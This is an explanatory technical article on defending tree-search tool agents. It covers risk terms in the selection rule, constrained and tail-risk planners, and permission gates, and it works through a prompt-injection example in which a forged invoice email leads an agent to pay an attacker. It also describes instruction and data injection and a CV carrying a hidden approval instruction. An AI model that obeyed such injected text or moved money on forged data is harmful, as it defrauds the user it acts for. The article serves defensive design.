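# Safety gating for tool-using AI agents that plan by tree search: risk terms in the selection rule and capability permissions on actions

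## What is safety gating during search, and what does it guard against?

Safety gating puts a check between an AI agent's plans and its actions. The agents discussed here are language models that work on tasks by calling tools, such as functions that search a mailbox or send money. Some of them plan by tree search, which means they grow a tree of possible tool calls and spend their effort on the branches that look promising. A developer can gate such an agent during the search by ranking risky branches lower or cutting them off. A developer can also set rules outside the model that limit which calls can run, regardless of how the planner ranks them.

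Most work on risk in tree search comes from planning theory, while most work on permissions comes from computer security. In planning theory, the planner is usually a program with a known list of moves and a simulator to try them in. A guarantee that holds for a planner with an exact simulator may fail for a language model whose information about the world is a long text written partly by strangers.

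### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". The software developer Simon Willison uses nearly the same wording but adds that the loop has a goal.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The agent program keeps a running text called the context, which starts with only the system prompt: the developer's instructions and a description of each available tool. When the user types a request, the program appends it and sends the whole context to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the function, appends the result to the context, and sends the longer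 context back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer.

Planning theory describes the same loop with states and actions. *ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the entire history so far, including every tool result, and a tool action as a tool together with all its argument values. The arguments matter for safety because paying one account and paying another are different actions, even though both call the same function.

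Take a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice in the inbox. The invoice is for €4,000 and appears to come from a supplier whom the user has paid before. In fact an attacker wrote the email, and the account number in it is the attacker's. The supplier's real account is in the user's address book. The agent's first call fetches the email, so its text now stands in the context, and there are three candidates for the next call:

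- A: look up the payee in the address book.
- B: pay the account given in the email.
- C: forward the invoice to a colleague.

B finishes the task in one call but loses the money. A takes an extra call and leads to paying the right account. C moves no money, but it passes the false account number to someone who might send money to it.

### From one path to a tree

Without search, the agent runs the first tool call the model outputs. The best-known version of this loop is ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result. Chittepu and colleagues point out that ReAct only moves forward and cannot recover from early mistakes. In *ToolTree*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize greedy tool planning in general, because a poor early choice spoils the steps that depend on it and the agent never considers the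 alternatives.

A searching agent asks the model for several candidate tool calls at each step and compares where they lead. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from two 2006 papers, one by Kocsis and Szepesvári and one by Coulom, and was first used in programs that play Go (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2021). Zhou, Yan and colleagues adapted it to language-model agents as LATS (*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, 2023). Each node of the tree is a state and each edge is an action. The search repeats four phases until its computing budget runs out.

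1. Selection. The planner starts at the root, which is the present state, and walks down the tree. At each node it follows the action with the highest score, until it reaches a node that has no children yet.
2. Expansion. The planner adds one or more children to that node. Game programs typically add a single one. LATS samples several actions from the language model and adds a child for each, which is how A, B and C would enter the tree.
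3. Simulation. The planner estimates how well things go from the new node. In the original method it plays random moves to the end of the game. For agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a fast rollout in which the model keeps taking its likeliest next step until the task ends or a depth limit stops it. LATS also has the language model score each new state.
4. Backpropagation. The planner carries the result $r$ back up the path to the root. Every action on the path has its visit count $n$ raised by one and its average $Q$ moved toward the result, by the rule $Q \leftarrow Q + (r - Q)/n$.

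The score in the selection phase normally comes from a rule called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees:

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $a$ is an action available in it. $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations so far that took $a$ from $s$. $N(s)$ is the number of times the planner has visited $s$, $n(s,a)$ is the number of those visits in which it took $a$, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The square root is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried. It shrinks as the planner tries $a$ and grows slowly while the planner tries other actions from $s$. The constant $c$ sets the weight of this bonus. Świechowski and colleagues give $\sqrt{2}$ as the usual value to try first if results lie between 0 and 1.

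As an example with invented numbers of how the rule treats the invoice, suppose the reward measures only whether the invoice gets paid and the planner has visited the root 20 times.

| Action | Visits $n$ | Average $Q$ | Bonus | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: look up the payee | 6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| B: pay the account in the email | 10 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 1.67 |
| C: forward the invoice | 4 | 0.3 | 1.22 | 1.52 |

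The planner visits B again. If B's average stays at 0.9, three more visits reduce its bonus enough for A to score higher, and the planner visits A again. When the search budget runs out, the agent picks one action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* takes the most-visited child of the root, while Świechowski and colleagues take the one with the best average. With the figures in the table, both rules pick B. The search has worked as designed, because $Q$ measures progress on the task, the bonus reflects how rarely an action has been visited, and neither accounts for harm to the user.

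People accept the extra computation because search often finds better plans. On GTA, a benchmark with 14 tools, Yang and colleagues measured average scores of 58.5 for ReAct, 64.8 for LATS and 67.0 for their own search method, all using GPT-4o. But the advantage depends on how good the scoring is. On machine-learning tasks that need 20 or more calls in a row, Chittepu and colleagues found that LATS also failed to produce valid sequences. The model's scores became inconsistent as the history grew, and the search came to favour failed branches over successful ones.

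### The agent's own mistakes

Even without an attacker, an agent can send money to the wrong place by misreading a digit in a genuine invoice or confusing two suppliers with similar names. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *GLIDE* how one plausible but unhelpful step can turn the agent onto a wrong path, where further errors accumulate. Chittepu and colleagues give an example from data analysis. If an agent keeps all its work in one table and modifies it with each call, a single wrong call can corrupt the table and force a restart. Restarting the analysis takes more computing time, but starting over may not be possible after a bank transfer.

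Search can both reduce and increase the risk of a dangerous action. Comparing branches can let the agent drop a bad idea that an agent without search would have acted on, but searching also generates many more ideas. If each proposal independently has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous call in a hundred proposals is about 63%. Whether the agent pursues that call depends on the scoring, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a language model acting as judge may score fluent but wrong steps highly.

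### Prompt injection

The other danger comes from an outsider who writes something the agent will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains prompt injection as a design error. Developers join their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treat the model's response as if a firm boundary had separated the two. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview, and the model complies.

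*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where hostile text is in the model's direct input, such as a user's message, from indirect injection, where the text arrives through a webpage, an email or a tool's response. Injected text can do more than produce a wrong answer, because it can change which tool an agent selects and which argument values it fills in. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) frames the problem as one of authority among three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults but that has no right to direct it. The agent cannot simply ignore the source because, as *PIPETTE* (2026) observes, the injection arrives alongside data that the agent must read to finish the job. For example, an invoice email may contain both the attacker's account number and the amount the agent needs.

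David C doubts that developers can ever fully fix this vulnerability. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so it doesn't keep commands and data apart as a database can. He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf, and argues that language models are inherently confusable.

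The attacker in the invoice story can exploit this in more than one way. The email might tell the agent to skip the address book and pay today. Choi and colleagues call this instruction injection, in which the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction and does the attacker's task. In what they call data injection, the model treats the attacker's text as trusted data, such as the sender field that the email service fills in, and carries out the user's own task with the attacker's values. The invoice email could forge a sender in this way, or it could contain only a false account number in an ordinary sentence, which the agent then uses without checking. A defence that looks only for injected instructions would find nothing in such an email.

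*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because competitors could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which call they had to provoke. However, most scenarios also required that the agent's final answer give no sign of the attack, which made them harder than real fraud in that respect. Even a 0.5% success rate can be enough for an attacker, because sending many emails is free.

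The contestants faced models running the plain loop, so the figures do not establish how a searching agent would fare. There is reason for concern, because LATS uses the same language model to propose actions and score the resulting states, and every state after the agent reads the email contains the injected text. An injected sentence could therefore lead the model both to add B to the tree and to give it a higher score.

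### Soft gates and hard gates

In planning theory, the standard way to state what the user wants from the agent is as a constrained decision problem. The planner must find the plan with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget. With $r_t$ and $c_t$ as the reward and cost of step $t$ and $d$ as the budget, the planner maximises $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$.

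Cost here means harm, which the planner counts separately from reward. If there is a 10% chance that the account in the email is false, paying €4,000 into it has an expected cost of €400. A budget of €100 would rule out the payment, however quickly it would finish the task. Świechowski et al., Zhu et al. and Chittepu et al. define decision processes for ordinary tree search with a reward but no cost, so a developer who wants such a limit has to add it.

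A soft gate lowers an action's rank so that the planner is less likely to choose it, while a hard gate makes the action impossible. With a soft gate on B, the planner can still choose B if its estimated reward is high enough, even if the attacker has inflated that estimate. A hard gate on B prevents this, but it also blocks the payment when the supplier really has changed banks.

The earliest place for a gate is the list of tools offered to the model, before it has proposed any action. If the developer leaves out the payment function, no email can make the agent call it. Chittepu and colleagues hide tools that don't belong to the current part of a task, which they call tool masking. They do it to make planning easier, but masking can also be used for safety. David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes material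 from some party has its privileges reduced to that party's. Under this rule the agent loses the payment function as soon as it opens the invoice, so the attacker can't trigger a payment, but the agent can't pay the user's bill either. A soft gate at this stage could be a line in the system prompt that tells the model to prefer the address book, but the model reads the attacker's text in the same context and may follow that instead.

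At expansion, the planner can reject a proposed call instead of adding it to the tree. ToolTree already does this by having a language model score each candidate call before it runs. The call enters the tree only if the score clears a threshold and the tool's input format fits the context. The score predicts usefulness, so B would probably score well and pass. A risk estimate used at the same step would be a hard gate if it kept B out of the tree, and a soft gate if it only made the planner explore B after A and C.

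The soft gate fits naturally in the selection step, because the planner already ranks actions there. Subtracting a risk term of 0.2 from B's score in the table above would lower it to 1.47, behind both A and C. However, *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) follows a common UCT convention and sets the score of an unvisited node to infinity, so that the planner selects each node at least once. Subtracting 0.2 from infinity leaves it unchanged, so under this convention the penalty can discourage the planner from selecting B only after it has visited B once.

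At execution, only the hard gate applies, because a single call remains and there is nothing to rank it against. David C wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards like this, which constrain what the system can do without using a language model. Such a safeguard may be a permission policy, a set of rules that allow or deny a call based on its name, arguments and context. It may instead require a capability, an unforgeable grant for particular operations on a particular resource. In the invoice example, the safeguard could compare the account number in the call with the address book and refuse B, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

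The check also has to cover calls the agent makes while searching. During expansion, LATS sends every sampled action to the environment and gets back a real observation, and ToolTree also runs its tools during the search. If such an agent were connected to a live bank account, it could look up the payee, pay the attacker and forward the invoice before comparing these three actions.

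## How is a risk term added to the selection rule?

A planner can take harm into account by subtracting a penalty from each action's UCT score:

$$\mathrm{score}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{n(s,a)}} - \lambda\,\hat R(s,a)$$

Here $\hat R(s,a)$ is an estimate of the harm that action $a$ would do in state $s$, and $\lambda$ is the weight the developer puts on that harm. If a finished task is worth 1 and $\hat R$ is a probability of harm, then $\lambda = 1$ means the developer would give up one finished task to avoid one certain harm. The estimate may be wrong, but the examples below take it as given.

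### A fixed penalty

The invoice example continues later in the search, with new invented numbers. The planner has visited the root 100 times, and $c$ is 0.5.

| Action | Visits | Average $Q$ | Estimated risk | Plain UCT | With $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: look up the payee | 40 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| B: pay the account in the email | 50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| C: forward the invoice | 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

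Plain UCT picks B. With $\lambda = 1$ the planner picks A, and B drops to last place. B leads A by 0.18 before the penalty but carries 0.38 more risk, so their penalised scores are equal at a $\lambda$ of about 0.48, and above that the planner picks A. As the search goes on, the bonuses shrink and the choice depends increasingly on the average values. B's lead in average value is $0.70 - 0.50 = 0.20$, which puts the switch at about 0.53. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the planner would therefore visit A next but still end up preferring B.

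The switching point also depends on the reward estimate. Suppose the text of the email raises the model's reward estimate for B from 0.70 to 0.95. With $\lambda = 1$, B's score rises to 0.70, above A's 0.65, and the planner picks B again even though its risk estimate hasn't changed.

An untried action has an infinite bonus, so no fixed penalty can prevent the first visit to B. The planner then keeps returning to B because $\ln N(s)$ keeps growing while the penalty stays the same, but the returns become rare. If the averages and risks in the table hold and $\lambda$ is 1, the planner will have visited B about 60 times after 10,000 visits to the root, only ten more than in the table.

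*Lookahead-R* (2026) uses a fixed penalty to choose tools for a language model. Its score for a candidate tool $j$ is

$$Q(j) + C\,P(j)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i N_i}}{1+N_j} - \beta\,\bar C(j)$$

where $P(j)$ is a prior estimate of how suitable the tool is, $N_j$ is its visit count, $\bar C(j)$ is its mean predicted cost, and $C$ and $\beta$ are constants. The denominator is $1+N_j$, so the bonus for an untried tool is finite and a large penalty can postpone the first visit. It can't postpone it forever, because the bonus grows with the total number of visits and eventually exceeds any fixed penalty. The paper calls the cost term "Safety-Aware Pruning", but the term only lowers a tool's rank, so it is a soft gate. The costs come from a learned model trained to predict timeouts for irrelevant or unsafe tools. That works for a tool that hangs. A transfer to the attacker's account goes through quickly,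 and the penalty would catch it only if the training data had marked such transfers as costly.

### Letting a budget set the penalty

Few developers could say whether the risk weight $\lambda$ should be 0.4 or 0.6, and the right value changes whenever the reward scale does. It is easier to set a budget for how much harm is tolerable. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning*, give language-model planners explicit budgets, though these limit the cost of carrying out actions, not harm to a user. They found that models such as GPT-4.1 often failed when the budget was tight, and that a tree search that tracked costs succeeded more often.

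A planner can also work out $\lambda$ from the budget while it searches. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this called CC-POMCP (cost-constrained partially observable Monte Carlo planning). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the planner can't see the true state of the world and has only a history $h$ of its actions and what it observed after each. A tool-using agent is in the same position, since it can read an email but can't observe who wrote it.

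The method starts from the constrained problem of the previous section, which asks for the highest expected reward at an expected cost of at most $d$. Write $V_R(\pi)$ and $V_C(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and cost of a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history. The Lagrangian form of the problem moves the constraint into the objective:

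$$\max_\pi\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[ V_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_C(\pi) - d\big) \right]$$

If a policy exceeds the budget, $V_C(\pi) - d$ is positive, so raising $\lambda$ can make the result arbitrarily low. If the policy is within the budget, the minimum over $\lambda$ is the reward itself. The maximisation therefore selects the best policy within the budget.

For any fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary planning problem with reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, which tree search can handle. CC-POMCP keeps two averages for each action, $Q_R$ for reward and $Q_C$ for cost, and selects the action with the highest value of

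$$Q_R(h,a) - \lambda\,Q_C(h,a) + \kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

where $\kappa$ plays the part of $c$. The form is the same as with the fixed penalty, but $Q_C$ averages the cost of everything that follows the action in the simulations. If looking up the payee often leads to a bad payment two steps later, that cost counts against the lookup as well.

After each simulation the planner takes the action $a$ that currently looks best at the root $h_0$, leaving out the bonus, and adjusts the weight:

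$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta_n\,\big(Q_C(h_0,a) - d\big)$$

The step size $\eta_n$ shrinks as the search proceeds. $\lambda$ rises when the favoured action's cost is above the budget and falls when it is below. Lee and colleagues prove that this direction is correct, because the best achievable value of the Lagrangian is convex in $\lambda$. They keep $\lambda$ between zero and an upper limit.

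This example uses the averages and risks from the table as $Q_R$ and $Q_C$, with a budget of 0.10. $\lambda$ starts at zero, and the step size is 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. B looks best at first, but its risk is 0.30 over the budget, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.30, then to 0.45 and 0.55. Now A looks best, and its risk is 0.08 under the budget, so $\lambda$ falls to 0.53. The updates overshoot by less and less, and $\lambda$ settles near 0.526, where A and B have the same penalised value.

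At that point neither action alone is best. A uses little of the budget and B exceeds it, so the planner chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected cost equal to the budget. In the example it picks B with probability 0.21, since $0.21 \times 0.40 + 0.79 \times 0.02 \approx 0.10$. This correctly solves the problem as stated and raises the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.54. However, an agent handling many such invoices would pay the account in the email about one time in five, which the budget permits because it limits only the average cost.

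Lee and colleagues first tested CC-POMCP on a small problem in which the best policy within the budget has to choose randomly between actions, and it found the right mixture. They then used Rocksample, in which a simulated Mars rover collects good rocks and leaves the map. Testing a rock costs 1, as does any action with a negative reward, and the budget was 1. CC-POMCP's average cost was 0.79 on the smallest map and 0.69 on the largest, which has more than seven million states. They compared it with a planner that maximised reward and refused any action whose estimated cost was over the budget. That planner's costs were about 13 to 16, because its early estimates put every action over the budget, so it chose at random.

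The trade-off between score and cost was clearer in the video game Pong, where the planner incurred a cost whenever its paddle was away from the centre of the screen. With a budget loose enough to have no effect, it won 21–0. With a budget of 50, it won about 21–3 at a cost of 49.95. At 30, the games were roughly even and the cost was slightly over the budget, at 30.40. At 20, it lost about 20–2 and the cost was well over the budget, at 25.36.

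The theorem behind CC-POMCP is about what happens as the number of simulations goes to infinity, so it does not promise that a search stopped after a few seconds respects the budget. The method also uses one $\lambda$ for the whole tree, and Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, showed that this can make the search too bold or too cautious. (Their version of the selection rule has a plus sign before the cost term, which contradicts the Lagrangian they start from; the sign should be a minus.)

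### Penalising the worst outcomes

A small certain loss and a rare large one can have the same average. Suppose one way of paying the supplier always costs €40 in fees, while another is free but has a 1% chance of losing the €4,000. Both have an expected cost of €40, so any budget on expected cost allows both or neither.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, separates them by averaging only over the worst outcomes. For a random cost $Z$ and a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

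$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

where $\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)$, the value at risk, is the smallest amount that the cost stays within with probability at least $u$. With $\alpha = 0.95$ the formula averages over the worst 5% of outcomes. The payment with the fee still scores €40. The free payment scores €800, because one in five of its worst outcomes loses the whole €4,000. A tail budget of €100 would allow the first and rule out the second.

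Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025) built this measure into the selection rule in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*. They write in the introduction that a smaller $\alpha$ reaches deeper into the tail, but under their own definition a larger $\alpha$ does. For the free payment, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives €80, 0.95 gives €800 and 0.99 gives €4,000. Later in the paper they describe a larger $\alpha$ as more risk-averse. A developer who followed the introduction would set $\alpha$ low to be careful and would get something close to the plain average.

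Their first algorithm, CVaR-MCTS, uses the same square root for reward and for cost. Call it $w$:

$$w(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+n(s,a)}}$$

For a single kind of cost, the planner selects the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \beta_R\,w(s,a) - \lambda_s\left(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(s,a) + \beta_C\,w(s,a) - B_s\right)$$

The first two terms are close to ordinary UCT. In the bracket, $\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(s,a)$ is the tail cost estimated from the simulations so far, $B_s$ is the budget remaining at this node, and $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ are constants. Each node has its own $\lambda_s$, unlike in CC-POMCP. If there are several kinds of cost, such as lost money and leaked data, each has its own weight and budget.

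The reward term that contains $w$ raises the score of a rarely tried action, so the paper accurately calls it an optimism bonus. The paper also uses that name for the cost term that contains $w$, but this term is inside the bracket with a minus sign in front, so it treats a rarely tried action as having a higher cost than estimated. The rule is therefore optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, which is reasonable for a safety rule.

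Both bonuses are multiples of $w(s,a)$, so they combine into one with the weight $\beta_R - \lambda_s\beta_C$. The proofs set both constants to $\sqrt 2$, so the combined weight is negative when $\lambda_s$ exceeds 1. The planner then avoids actions because it has rarely tried them. The $1+n(s,a)$ in the denominator keeps the bonus of an untried action finite, so with a negative weight its score falls as the node collects visits, and the planner may never try it. That would keep an untried B out of the plan, but it would also keep out an untried A, and the planner would have no way to learn that A is the safe choice.

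The remaining budget $B_s$ looks as if it should favour cheap actions, but it is the same number for every action at the node. It adds $\lambda_s B_s$ to all the scores and leaves their order unchanged, and the paper's own proof cancels it for this reason. The budget matters only through its effect on $\lambda_s$:

$$\lambda_s \leftarrow \left[\lambda_s + \eta_t\left(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha - B_s\right)\right]_+, \qquad B_s \leftarrow B_s - \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(s,a)$$

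The subscript $+$ means a negative result becomes zero. As in CC-POMCP, the weight rises when the estimated cost is over the budget and falls when it is under. The weight starts at zero, so risk doesn't affect the first selections.

The pseudocode applies the second update after every simulation. Costs are never negative, so $B_s$ could only shrink. With enough simulations it would fall below zero, making $\lambda_s$ grow without limit even for an action well within the original budget. The proof instead treats $B_s$ as the original budget minus the cost incurred between the root and the node, which is probably the better version to implement.

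### The Wasserstein correction

A tail estimate is based on few samples. After 100 simulations of an action, the worst 5% are five outcomes, and a disaster with a 1% chance of occurring in each simulation has a 37% chance of never appearing. Zhang and colleagues address this with a second algorithm, W-MCTS, which estimates how bad the tail could be if the true distribution of outcomes differed somewhat from the observed one.

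They measure the difference by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. The planner considers every distribution within a distance $\varepsilon_s$ of the observed one and uses an upper bound on the worst CVaR among them:

$$C_{\mathrm{worst}}(s,a) = \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(s,a) + L_C\,\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

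This replaces the plain estimate in the selection rule. The constant $L_C$ is $1/(1-\alpha)$, or 20 for $\alpha = 0.95$, and $\varepsilon_0$ sets how much the planner allows for error in its samples. If the largest possible cost is 1 and $\varepsilon_0 = 1$, the correction is 2 after 100 visits and 0.2 after 10,000.

As printed, the correction depends on $N(s)$, the number of visits to the node, not to the action. It is therefore the same for every action at the node and, like the budget, cancels when actions are compared. W-MCTS could choose differently from CVaR-MCTS only if the correction also entered the update of $\lambda_s$, which the paper doesn't specify. The proof of its performance bound uses $n(s,a)$, the number of visits to the action. With that count, the correction would penalise the actions the planner knows least about, as intended.

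### How many visits the guarantee needs

Zhang and colleagues prove what they call PAC guarantees, short for "probably approximately correct". For CVaR-MCTS, suppose the estimated tail cost is within the budget $d$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true tail cost is at most $d + \varepsilon$, provided that the planner has visited each node at least

$$\left(\frac{2}{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

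times, where $K$ is the number of kinds of cost. The formula already includes the theorem's value for $\beta_C$, which is $\sqrt 2$. Take $\alpha = 0.95$, an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, $\delta = 0.05$ and one kind of cost. The fraction is $2/0.005 = 400$, and its square is 160,000. The logarithm is $\ln 40 \approx 3.69$. The product is about 590,000 visits for each node.

The figure is this large mostly because the estimate depends on outcomes deep in the tail. With $\alpha = 0.9$ it falls to about 148,000, and with $\alpha = 0.99$ it rises to almost 15 million. Adding more kinds of cost hardly changes it, because $K$ is inside a logarithm. A program that simulates a board game may be able to run this many simulations. If a language model takes one second per simulation, 590,000 simulations take almost seven days for a single node.

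The proof also has a gap. Partway through, it sets the number of samples equal to the planning horizon (the number of steps the plan looks ahead), and it ends with a bound on the horizon. The paper gives no reason to equate these two different quantities.

The guarantee for W-MCTS does not require a minimum number of visits. It holds with probability at least $1 - 2/T^2 - 2e^{-2\varepsilon_0^2}$ after $T$ simulations, provided the corrected cost is within the budget. For $\varepsilon_0$ below about 0.59, this bound is negative and therefore guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee needs an $\varepsilon_0$ of about 1.36. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the correction is then so large that reducing it to 0.1 takes about 74,000 visits, so the method still needs many visits.

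### Tests in a grid and in traffic

Zhang and colleagues first ran both algorithms on a grid where some cells are hazards. Plain tree search tended to take the diagonal and often stepped on hazards, while CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS went around them and brought the tail cost under the budget within 2,000 episodes. They then used a driving simulator with four road layouts and 30 runs for each. The results on the highway, where every step's cost and reward lies between 0 and 1, were typical:

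| Planner | Average reward | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.9$ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tree search | 0.414 | 0.695 | 0.573 |
| C-MCTS, an earlier constrained planner | 0.535 | 0.563 | 0.448 |
| Risk-Averse MCTS | 0.666 | 0.417 | 0.313 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.298 | 0.221 |
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.236 | 0.148 |

The order was the same on the other three layouts. The two new planners clearly had fewer bad outcomes, but it is hard to tell whether the budget contributed. The paper sets the budget at 0.2 times the horizon of 20 steps, or 4. If the CVaR column covers a whole drive, even plain tree search was far below the budget. If it is an average per step, the matching budget is 0.2, and W-MCTS exceeded it on all four layouts.

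It is also odd that plain tree search, which optimises only for reward, earned half as much of it as W-MCTS. In these tasks, a driver who avoids crashes presumably also keeps up speed and stays in lane, so caution and reward go together. In the invoice example, caution conflicts with reward because the risky payment finishes the task fastest. The driving results don't show how much reward a tail penalty would lose in a case like that.

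### Maximising the tail of returns

A newer approach drops the separate cost and the budget. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents two planners, CATSO and PATSO, that search for the plan whose bad outcomes are least bad. They compute CVaR on returns (total rewards) instead of costs, so the bad tail is the low end. They also define the level the other way round, as the fraction $\tau$ of outcomes to average over, so a smaller $\tau$ restricts the average to worse outcomes.

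If one action always returns 5 and another returns 10 or 0 with equal chances, both average 5, so a planner that stores only averages can't tell them apart. CATSO and PATSO instead store the distribution of results for each action. CATSO counts how many results fall nearest to each point on a grid of values, while PATSO keeps the observed values and merges close ones when memory runs short.

To select an action, both use Thompson sampling, which means that they draw at random one distribution that would fit the results so far and act as if it were the true one. The planner computes the CVaR of the drawn distribution, written $\tilde c_\tau(s,a)$, and picks the action with the highest value of

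$$\tilde c_\tau(s,a) + C\,\frac{N(s)^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

The rule has no $\lambda$ and no budget, so harm affects selection only if the developer has built it into the reward, for instance by giving a €4,000 loss a large negative reward. The planner also tries every action once before applying the formula, so, like UCT with a fixed penalty, it does not prevent a first visit to B.

The two approaches also differ in which tail they measure. CVaR-MCTS limits the CVaR of the plan's total cost. CATSO and PATSO use a nested CVaR, calculated at each step from the CVaR values of the next step. Suppose the user loses €4,000 only if two independent checks both fail, each with a 10% chance. Both fail 1% of the time, so the average loss over the worst 10% of all outcomes is €400. The nested calculation starts with the second check. Its worst 10% of outcomes are all failures, so reaching it after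 a first failure counts as a €4,000 loss. The worst 10% of outcomes at the first check are also all failures, so the whole plan counts as a €4,000 loss. Nesting keeps the planner's ranking of plans consistent from one step to the next, but it can greatly understate how much a second safeguard reduces the risk.

Trinh and colleagues tested the planners in five simulated environments and compared them with three planners that maximise averages. In a maze with a guarded shortcut, the standard UCT planner incurred a severe penalty in an average of about 62 of 200 trial runs, compared with 1.3 for CATSO and none for PATSO. In a betting game, UCT went bankrupt about 21 times, PATSO 8 and CATSO 2. In a route-planning task, however, CATSO did worse than UCT, with 3.4 severe outcomes against 2.8, and only PATSO avoided them.

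The treasure game shows what a planner gives up when it judges choices only by their worst outcomes. The safe choice gives a reward of 2. The risky one has a 40% chance of gaining 500 and otherwise loses 10, for an average of 194. CATSO and PATSO chose the safe option. Someone who could accept a loss of 10 would want the risky one, and a cost budget of 10 would have allowed it. The same caution suits the user in the invoice example, because finishing a call sooner is worth little compared with €4,000.

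No experiment compares CATSO and PATSO with CVaR-MCTS, since Trinh and colleagues' baselines were all planners that optimize average outcomes. CC-POMCP, CVaR-MCTS, CATSO and PATSO have all been tested in games, grids and simulators, without a language model proposing the actions. Trinh and colleagues ran 10,000 to 100,000 simulations per search. At one second per simulation, an agent would need almost three hours to choose a single action, even with 10,000 simulations.

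## When should a branch be removed instead of penalised?

Removing a branch prevents the planner from choosing it even if its reward estimate rises far enough to outweigh a penalty. But removal is only as reliable as the test that decides which branches to remove. Some planners use a learned prediction of future cost as the test, and others use a proof that the agent can still avoid disaster.

### Pruning on a predicted cost

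*C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) trains such a test before the agent goes into use. The method assumes two simulators, a slow, accurate one for training and a fast, rough one for the search. It runs a planner in the accurate simulator at many values of the risk weight $\lambda$, so the data include cautious runs, reckless runs and many borderline states, where the choice of action decides whether the run stays within budget. It then trains several neural networks, together called a safety critic, on these data to predict the total cost that follows an action.

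The search is ordinary UCT except at expansion. At a leaf with state $s_t$, $t$ steps below the root, the planner takes four steps:

1. It runs every network on each available action and computes the mean and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the predicted costs.
2. It sets aside any action whose $\sigma$ is above a threshold $\sigma_{\max}$, because the networks disagree about it.
3. For each remaining action $a$, it adds the mean prediction $\hat Q_C$ to the cost already incurred on the path from the root. It marks the action unsafe if the total exceeds the budget $d$:

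$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i c(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^t\,\hat Q_C(s_t,a) > d$$

4. It adds a child for every action that it has not marked unsafe.

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later costs count for less.

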